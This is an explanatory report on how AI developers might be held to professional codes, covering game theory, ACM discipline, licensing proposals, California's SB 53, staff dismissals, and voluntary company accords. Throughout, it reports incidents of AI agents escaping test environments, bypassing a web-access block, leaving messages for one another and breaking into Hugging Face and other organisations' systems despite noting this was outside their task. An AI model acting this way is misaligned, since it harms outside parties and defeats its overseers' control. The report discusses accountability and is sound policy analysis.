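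A simple game shows when a code needs penalties and when trust might be enough. Ana and Ben work for rival AI companies, and each can refuse an unsafe task or do it. Doing it brings a gain in pay and promotion, which is given an invented value of 3.

Suppose that harms add up, and each person who goes along gains 3 but does 2 of harm to both of them. If Ben refuses, Ana gets 3 − 2 = 1 by going along and 0 by refusing. If Ben goes along, she gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 by going along and −2 by refusing. Going along leaves her 1 better off whatever Ben does, and he faces the same choice. So both go along and end up with −1, when both could have had 0 by refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to refuse doesn't solve it, because each would still do better by breaking the promise, but a penalty above 1 for going along does. With a penalty of 2, going along would give Ana −1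 if Ben refuses and −3 if he doesn't, compared with 0 and −2 for refusing.

Suppose instead that there is one possible disaster, which does 4 of harm to each of them if either goes along. If Ben refuses, Ana gets 0 by refusing and 3 − 4 = −1 by going along, so she does better to refuse. If Ben goes along, the disaster happens whatever Ana does. She then gets −4 by refusing and −1 by going along, so she does better to go along.

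| Choices | Ana's result if harms add up | Ana's result if there is one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ana goes along, Ben refuses | 1 | −1 |
| Ana refuses, Ben goes along | −2 | −4 |
| Both go along | −1 | −1 |

When one disaster threatens both of them, Ana should refuse even without a penalty if she thinks Ben is more than 75% likely to refuse. In a large industry, she would need more confidence in each person. She would have to be about 97% sure of each if the outcome depended on ten other people deciding independently, and about 99.7% sure if it depended on a hundred. Even a small penalty of 1 would lower the confidence she needs in Ben from 75% to 50%.

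The game in which harms add up fits most AI work better. A rushed release or a leaky test does damage whether or not other companies behave well. The real situation is also worse than the game, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. The break-in hit Hugging Face, but the staff who ran the test worked elsewhere. If Ana felt none of the harm from her own work, going along would leave her 3 better off, and only a penalty above 3 would stop her.

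The game with one disaster better describes the fear that a single developer could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Even in that game, trust works only among people who agree about the danger. Someone who put the harm at 2 rather than 4 would go along even if they were sure Ben would refuse.

Refusing is even harder when an employer can replace the researcher. If Ana's employer gives her task to a colleague, she takes the full penalty of 3 and prevents no harm unless the colleague refuses too and takes the same penalty. Strümke and colleagues therefore propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, so that an employer could not find a willing substitute. They accept that "AI developer" would be hard to define and that professional codes might achieve less than they hope. A company could also avoid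 a national licence by moving the work abroad. The substitute may now be an AI model, since Anthropic says that its model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the company's internal code.

Researchers who don't need a licence to work can sometimes refuse a project successfully if enough of them join in. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for AI work. But Strümke and colleagues point to AI ethics researchers who lost their jobs after raising subjects that were awkward for their employer. Shame can also punish researchers, as it did the scientist who edited human embryos. A University of Oxford project on codes for AI calls this kind of influence "soft power". Such influence works only if colleagues find out what somebody did, and most unsafe decisions inside an AI company stay private.

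### What AI company staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter does not call for a slowdown now, and it asks for less than some news coverage suggested. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

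The list had 1,134 names that day, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By early August it had 1,376, according to the Berliner Zeitung. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Their reason closely matches the game in which harms add up. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. Axios used the game's name in a headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted when he signed that companies could run into competition law if they tried to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted the United States to begin with more openness about training and internal use, then build the capacity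 for international agreements that countries can check.

None of the signatories promised in the statement to refuse any work themselves. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI developers reason "If we don't do it, somebody else will", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. People who think this way see little point in a stricter personal code and want a rule that also binds other developers.

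The statement is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. By one count on the first day, the signatories made up about 4% of staff across three companies (9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google). Most of them risked little by signing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests some still saw a risk.

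Critics disagreed about whether it went too far or not far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused it of "softpedaling" that danger. Opponents of a slowdown fear that the United States would lose its lead to China. A slowdown could also hurt the stock market, about 40% of which depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

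### Doing only what the code requires

Enforcement also has drawbacks. The philosopher Paula Boddington, who worked on the University of Oxford project and wrote its book, warned that codes can encourage people to "work to rule", doing only what the text demands. Researchers in other fields, for example, have shopped around for a lenient ethics board. She thought this especially worrying for safety. An engineer required to try to break out of a test environment could make one feeble attempt and tick the box. A code can also make an organisation complacent, or lead its staff to think that ethics is somebody else's job.

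Interviews with AI ethics staff in industry support part of this warning. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that these employees have little room to make decisions. They could push for product changes by citing regulation or product quality, but those arguments were too weak to get companies to act on wider concerns. So companies may well do only the minimum. But the interviews also suggest that staff can use a requirement to argue for changes.

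Boddington still supported codes. She wanted institutions to back them with whistleblower protection and a supportive culture, revise them as the facts change, and invite sceptics to challenge them. Minimal compliance is also an improvement where people would otherwise do less. If a rule had required OpenAI's staff to keep automated alarms running during the hacking test, the alarms would have worked just as well even if an engineer resented the rule.

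Rules that depend on effort or imagination, such as a duty to look for ways a test could go wrong, are more vulnerable to box-ticking. For corporate codes in general, Schell-Busey recommends the criminologist John Braithwaite's "enforcement pyramid", in which regulators try persuasion first and use sanctions only when a stronger deterrent is needed.

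## Who could discipline a researcher who breaks the code?

At present, mainly the researcher's employer could discipline them. Professional societies, conferences, universities and funders can also punish misconduct, but they can't stop a researcher from building AI for a company that wants to employ them. Mittelstadt was referring to this gap when he wrote that AI development lacks the accountability found in medicine. Chinmayi Sharma, the Fordham University law professor who wants engineers to be able to object without resigning, would close it by requiring a licence for commercial AI work. Whistleblower laws instead protect colleagues who report a breach.

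### The powers that exist

| Who can act | Strongest sanction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Professional societies | Expulsion | Engineers who never joined; expelled members can keep working |
| Conferences and journals | Rejecting papers, banning authors | Work that nobody submits for publication |
| Universities and funders | Dismissal, withholding a grant | Research that a company pays for and runs itself |
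| Employers | Dismissal | Conduct that the employer wanted |

Under the 2022 version of its published procedure, ACM expects a complaint within 180 days of the alleged violation, with the relevant rule and the facts. The chair of its ethics committee can drop the complaint, offer the accused member a way to put things right, or open an inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months. If the chair finds a violation and the member contests the penalty, ACM's governing council hears the case in private. The council decides whether the violation more likely than not took place, and it can impose a penalty only if three-quarters of all its members vote for one. The chair can instead offer a hearing before three council members picked at random, two of whom must agree. The accused can then appeal to ACM's president.

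The ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through suspension and publishing bans, to expulsion. Some bans can last a lifetime, according to SIGCHI, the ACM's group for research on how people use computers. The Australian Computer Society has a similar system, and its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* invites anyone to complain about a member.

Much of this would be of little use after an accident at an AI company, because engineers don't need to belong to ACM to work there. ACM also keeps its proceedings confidential, and a participant who talks about a case may break the code. ACM may tell its members the result of a council vote, but it doesn't have to. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, notes that some people think ACM should say more about its findings. Secrecy protects people from false accusations, but it also leaves other engineers knowing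 little about what the code forbids in practice.

ACM's leaders can also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, or if it concerns a matter under legal action or government investigation. The Hugging Face break-in arguably meets both conditions, since OpenAI employs the staff and Alabama's attorney general has demanded evidence. Complaints are normally due within 180 days, so one about the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would have to arrive by 24 December 2026. The deadline for complaints about anyone who ignored the message board in late May passed in November, although the chair can accept late complaints.

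A conference has even less power to discipline researchers. OpenAI's staff were running an internal test, so NeurIPS had no paper to reject. Stanford's trial made an ethics review a condition of certain grants, so it does not bind a company that pays for its own research.

Only the employer can take away a researcher's income, and the employer decides what counts as misconduct. A company can dismiss a researcher for setting up a leaky test environment or for telling outsiders about one, and it has a stronger commercial reason to punish the disclosure.

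### A licence to build AI

Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), traces harmful AI to engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or are ordered not to. One of her examples comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Within months, developers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease and predict its course, and some hospitals used them on patients. A review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and researchers who examined the tools blamed basic errors in training and testing. Sharma proposes treating such errors as malpractice.

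Her model is medicine, which was once in a worse state than AI is now. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and patients sued doctors in unprecedented numbers. Doctors responded by campaigning for compulsory licences, and medical schools lengthened their courses and added entrance exams.

Sharma's scheme begins with training. Many universities teach AI, but very few of their degrees require a course in safety, security or ethics. She would make such courses compulsory, and candidates would then have to show that they were competent before they could practise.

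Under Sharma's proposal, a federal board would issue the licences. She prefers a single national board because AI products cross state lines. American states license most professions, but the federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. To stop the profession from running the board for its own benefit, she suggests that half its members should be people who don't practise AI engineering, including lay people.

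The board's first task would be to define AI engineering. Sharma thinks the definition must include training a model and probably includes configuring one. She leaves the board to decide whether it also includes compiling training data and testing models. She wants the definition kept out of the statute so that the board can change it. The board could later create several grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once did.

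The board and professional associations would then write technical standards. Sharma's example is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting criteria, testing them and taking public comments. By comparison, she calls existing AI standards, including ACM's code, "threadbare".

Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board about an engineer who ignored the standards. Like a state medical board, it would investigate, send serious cases to a formal hearing and allow appeals. It could fine engineers, require more training, restrict the kind of work they do, or suspend or revoke their licences. If an engineer refused an order, any replacement would have the same duties, as with the licence that Strümke and colleagues proposed.

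Injured people could also sue. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, and it may disregard industry custom. In a malpractice case, the standard is what competent members of the profession customarily do, and experts from the profession must testify to it. American courts have generally refused to apply malpractice law to computing because the field has no licences or enforceable code of conduct. Sharma expects licensing to change this. Victims could then sue an engineer they had never hired, and the engineer could not use a contract's small print to avoid liability.

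She expects employers to buy the insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. Victims would then have somebody able to pay them, and managers would have a reason not to push staff into risky decisions. Malpractice law would also protect careful engineers. An engineer who followed a minority view with responsible support in the field would not be liable merely because the system failed.

### Work outside the licence

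Sharma exempts academic research and open-source work, in which people publish software or models for others to use and change. Professions traditionally license people who sell expertise to a public that cannot judge it, but other scientists can judge a scientist's work. A doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Sharma accepts that research and open-source projects may need other kinds of rules.

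The comparison with a medical laboratory is weaker for AI agents. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the people running them were testing, which Sharma doesn't firmly include in AI engineering. A board could therefore conclude that nobody involved needed a licence. It could avoid this by requiring a licence for anybody who runs a highly capable model that might gain access to outside computers, whether or not the model is for sale.

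Licensing would also be hard to enforce on open-source work. A commenter on *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024), a blog post about Sharma's idea, wrote that he could build a model however he liked and share it directly with other people. For now, this objection is stronger for small models, because nobody can train a frontier model at home. But people without a licence can alter a powerful model once a company has published its weights.

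Sharma suggests that the profession might forbid the open release of highly capable models, in which case Meta could not order its engineers to publish one. Such a ban would work on the licensed staff of American companies but would have no effect on volunteers or on a foreign company that published its weights.

### Objections to licensing

In October 2026 Sharma discussed the proposal again in an interview with Gosier. She said she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon, and had written mainly about harms such as misinformation and bias. She now described an association that would set standards, investigate and discipline its members, and protect them. She called this "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers would first need to meet freely, share information and build common skills, which is how she thinks professions develop. Her article had also warned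 that the process could take years, but it gave more space to the licence.

The sharpest legal objection is that AI has no agreed standard of care. *AI Malpractice* (2024), by the law professor Choi, found little agreement about what AI builders owe the public. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argued for shifting the law's attention from AI systems to the people who build them. But for the immediate future Choi prefers strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. Courts could later apply the malpractice standard to decisions on which experts disagree, and ordinary negligence where experts settle on baseline standards. The reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, also preferred strict liability for now.

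Sharma replies that a young field without agreed standards needs professional institutions to produce them. She adds that no profession has complete standards, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Her answer is convincing for narrow practices that engineers could agree on within months, such as trying to break out of a test environment before using it. It is less convincing for making a frontier model safe, because nobody yet has a reliable method for a board to require.

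Customary care also judges engineers by what other engineers do. If leaky test environments are common, as the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest, an engineer who built one could argue that it met the profession's usual standard. To rule out that defense, the board would have to set standards above current practice, and courts would have to judge engineers by them.

Professions can also use licences to protect themselves from competition. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the rules are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences are a pretext for keeping out competitors, and that doctors have used their control of medical boards to limit entry. The boards can also be too lenient, partly because they lack money and staff.

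Sharma's remedies are lay members, a proper budget, open proceedings and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does for accounting standards. She also relies on competition law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims, but she wants a federal board, which that ruling did not address. The risk is particular to AI because a few companies employ many of the leading experts and could dominate the writing of the standards. Sharma thinks licences would weaken those companies, because an engineer with a recognised qualification could leave and persuade investors to back a rival.

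It is hard to find the person at fault in a large team. Sharma bases her solution on the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. She says the main engineer verbally approved an unsafe change and assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI association could likewise hold whoever gives a product final approval responsible for everything from its training data to its safety tests.

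This rule would give the person signing a strong reason to refuse a rushed launch, but it could also make one engineer a scapegoat for executives, who would need no licence. The malpractice suits and insurance in Sharma's scheme should reduce that risk, since the company would bear some of the cost.

Sharma's scheme is harder to apply to work done by AI agents, because it assumes that people make the engineering decisions. AI models already write most of the code at Anthropic, and a board cannot suspend a model's licence. The rule about seals could cover this work if whoever approves it has to answer for it as their own. But an engineer may approve far more code than anyone could read, and then their signature would be weak evidence that the code is safe. Nobody approved the intrusion in the Hugging Face case, so a board could discipline only the people who designed the test, approved its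 isolation or let it continue.

A company could also move the work abroad. Sharma comes closest to addressing this when she tells Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless rival countries agree to do the same, because comparably powerful models are coming out of China. The same reasoning applies to licences. Requiring a licensed engineer to approve every product sold in the United States, wherever it was built, would partly solve the problem, but it would not cover a model that a company developed and used entirely overseas.

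### Reporting a breach under California's SB 53

A disciplinary board can act only if it learns what happened, so whistleblower protection matters whether or not researchers are licensed. The main American example of such protection is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that also requires AI developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of it, such as a company's failure to report a serious incident or follow its published safety framework. The law also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. That definition could cover only a small safety team or almost everyone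 who works on information security, and the courts may have to decide which.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also arise in one of a few ways, such as an AI model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large it is. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises an exception for risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and points out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful.

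Covered employees can take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their boards every quarter. But the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law puts a legal responsibility on companies but a far greater moral one on their employees.

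Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask the court for an order against the employer. The law also shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. These lawsuits are a bigger threat to a company than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. Other breaches of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million.

Contractors have no such protection. A late change to the bill removed them from the whistleblower section, according to the California State Assembly. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangers, so some of the people best placed to notice a problem lack this protection. The Institute thinks contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees.

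Confidentiality agreements are the other main limit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure. A confidentiality agreement can still cover everything else, including a model's design and concerns about smaller dangers that break no law. Journalists and outside researchers are also not on the list of recipients for protected disclosures. Employees therefore have to make a legal judgement before they speak, and they could lose their job if they get it wrong.

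In the Hugging Face case, a member of OpenAI's safety staff might have wanted to warn the attorney general in June that agents were leaving one another messages. To count as reporting a catastrophic risk, the employee would have needed good reason to expect harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents eventually took four private code repositories, far less than that. The employee would have been safer reporting a broken law, for example if OpenAI had departed from its own safety framework. SB 53 requires incident reports, but it has no protected internal channel for warnings that an incident might happen.

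### Protection in Europe and in Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people. It protects contractors and, as the Institute notes, family members, which matters in an industry where both partners in a couple often work for AI companies. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of that Act. But the directive is about breaches of EU law, so it offers less to someone who wants to warn about a danger that no law forbids.

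US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights.

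### Three recent cases

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. Balesni had been urging AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, without sharing company secrets. Greenblatt also helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had complained internally that the investigators from METR would not get enough access. Balesni and Korbak had both exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically.

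OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, without saying what it was. The three deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to switch off almost a year earlier. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence.

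Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 may not help them much. Greenblatt was neither a public authority nor a colleague, so messages to him would not count as protected reports. Their internal complaints would count only if they concerned a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

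Jacob Coxon avoided the risk of dismissal by announcing that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. His warning on social media reached far more people than a report to the attorney general would have. According to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, it drew a broader response from lawmakers, including some Republicans, than earlier warnings by AI company staff. But a researcher who leaves can't see what the company does next.

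The third case is in court. In June 2026 Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it and its parent, SpaceX. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Kim says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported that the lawsuit claims Ba would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and once told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway". Neither company had commented publicly on these allegations when the reports appeared.

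Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of danger alone. That may be why he alleges in his complaint that the lack of safeguards "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts.

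## What have AI companies promised in voluntary codes?

The leading AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to keep them from doing damage, and to let outsiders check that work. These codes bind the company, so they still apply after the engineers who built a model have left. They also cover decisions that no single engineer makes, such as how much to spend on safety.

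### Rules for companies and rules for models

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a typical company code. OpenAI tracks whether its models could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or improving AI itself. If a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, it reaches the "High" level, and OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model could open up new routes, it reaches the "Critical" level, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

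A model code, by contrast, applies to the AI itself. Microsoft published a 37-page draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, in September 2026, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the draft forbids Microsoft's models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, manipulate people on a large scale or try to evade human oversight. It also forbids them to claim to be conscious, because Microsoft thinks that imitating consciousness would make AI harder to control. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and plans to train its models on a revised version from 2027.

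When a model breaks a code written for it, nobody can fine or dismiss the model. The company can only retrain, restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI's agents often noted that attacking Hugging Face fell outside their task but attacked anyway, so a model may break a rule it recognises. A model code therefore does little to hold a company to account unless the company also promises to measure how often its models break the rules and to publish the results. Microsoft asked the public where its language was "too loose to evaluate". The ban on large-scale manipulation may be one example, since a tester would need to know how many people count as large-scale and what separates manipulation from persuasion.

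### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models as well as AI far beyond human ability. Four of the executives run companies that develop frontier models: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The other two were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

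Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the signatories agreed to it, but neither signed. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

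The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

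National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that companies in finance and healthcare already work in much this way. Unlike the arrangements in those industries, the accord has no legal force, no penalties and no government agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also has no timetable and does not name the auditors or say what they must test. None of its four layers requires anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

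The clause on hacking is the most specific part of the accord. If the accord had existed in July, OpenAI would have violated it with the break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of what its staff intended. The duty to have controls would have made less difference, because several of the companies already followed some of the accord's practices and the model behind the break-in bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). An outside auditor might have found the weakness in that mechanism, but only with permission to examine test environments as well as finished products. The accord lets each company and its auditor decide whether audits cover test environments.

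A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that this lets the government punish signatories who break their promises. Cato, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a good balance between flexibility and enforcement. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". It could more easily prove that a company had never hired an auditor, but without a deadline the company could say it was still looking for one.

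### The Hiroshima and EU codes

The G7 group of wealthy democracies adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing reports on what a model can and cannot do, protecting model weights, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code covers more ground than the accord and has the backing of several governments, but it has no penalties either. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but nobody verifies the answers.

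The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet the duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on every company offering general-purpose models in the EU. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to makers of the most powerful models. They promise to write and follow a safety framework, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

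A company that signs the code can use it as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, mainly checks whether the company is doing what the code requires. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission can still fine a signatory for breaking the Act, though it takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. A signatory that ignores the code loses its main evidence of compliance.

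Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's chief executive had drafted the accord, but the company stayed out of the code, which has legal consequences. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. Meta's choices are what one would expect if it preferred promises that nobody can enforce, though it may have had other reasons.

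The EU code is also more precise than the accord. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, counted from when the company learns of the model's role, while the accord sets no such deadline. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If the break-in counted as a serious breach, and if the Act covers tests inside a company, the first report was due by 25 July. Anybody with access to the report could check whether OpenAI met that deadline.

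### Have companies kept their promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined later. The best measurement of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what all 16 companies had publicly disclosed.

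The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero on this scale may still have protected its weights, because the study measured what companies had made public, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise, and Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. A high score is also limited evidence of safety, since OpenAI came first in 2025 and its agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

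The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index of eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human ability. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on what the Institute thinks a safe company should do, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise.

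Events in 2026 provide a rougher test of these promises. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI had another failure after the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, a fault in its network filters let an internal model connect to the internet during training, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, then resumed training 11 days later. The companies had promised to manage such risks, but their controls failed. The public knows about these cases largely because the companies disclosed them, so a company that discloses nothing can look safer than it is.

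### Agreeing on limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI went beyond promises about process and proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their AI may become. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argued that even an AI with good values could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it crossed each one. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and it wanted other developers to commit to the same.

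OpenAI suggested defining a limit in terms of perplexity. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual in the field, a loss of L means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e to the power −L. The test text is OpenAI's own computer code.

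GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, or 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began solving important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, around 50%, but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to promise not to cross an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI better. One such improvement would be a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

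Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit because it measures a model after pre-training, while much of the recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows. He illustrated this with OpenAI's models and a score based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures.

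| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

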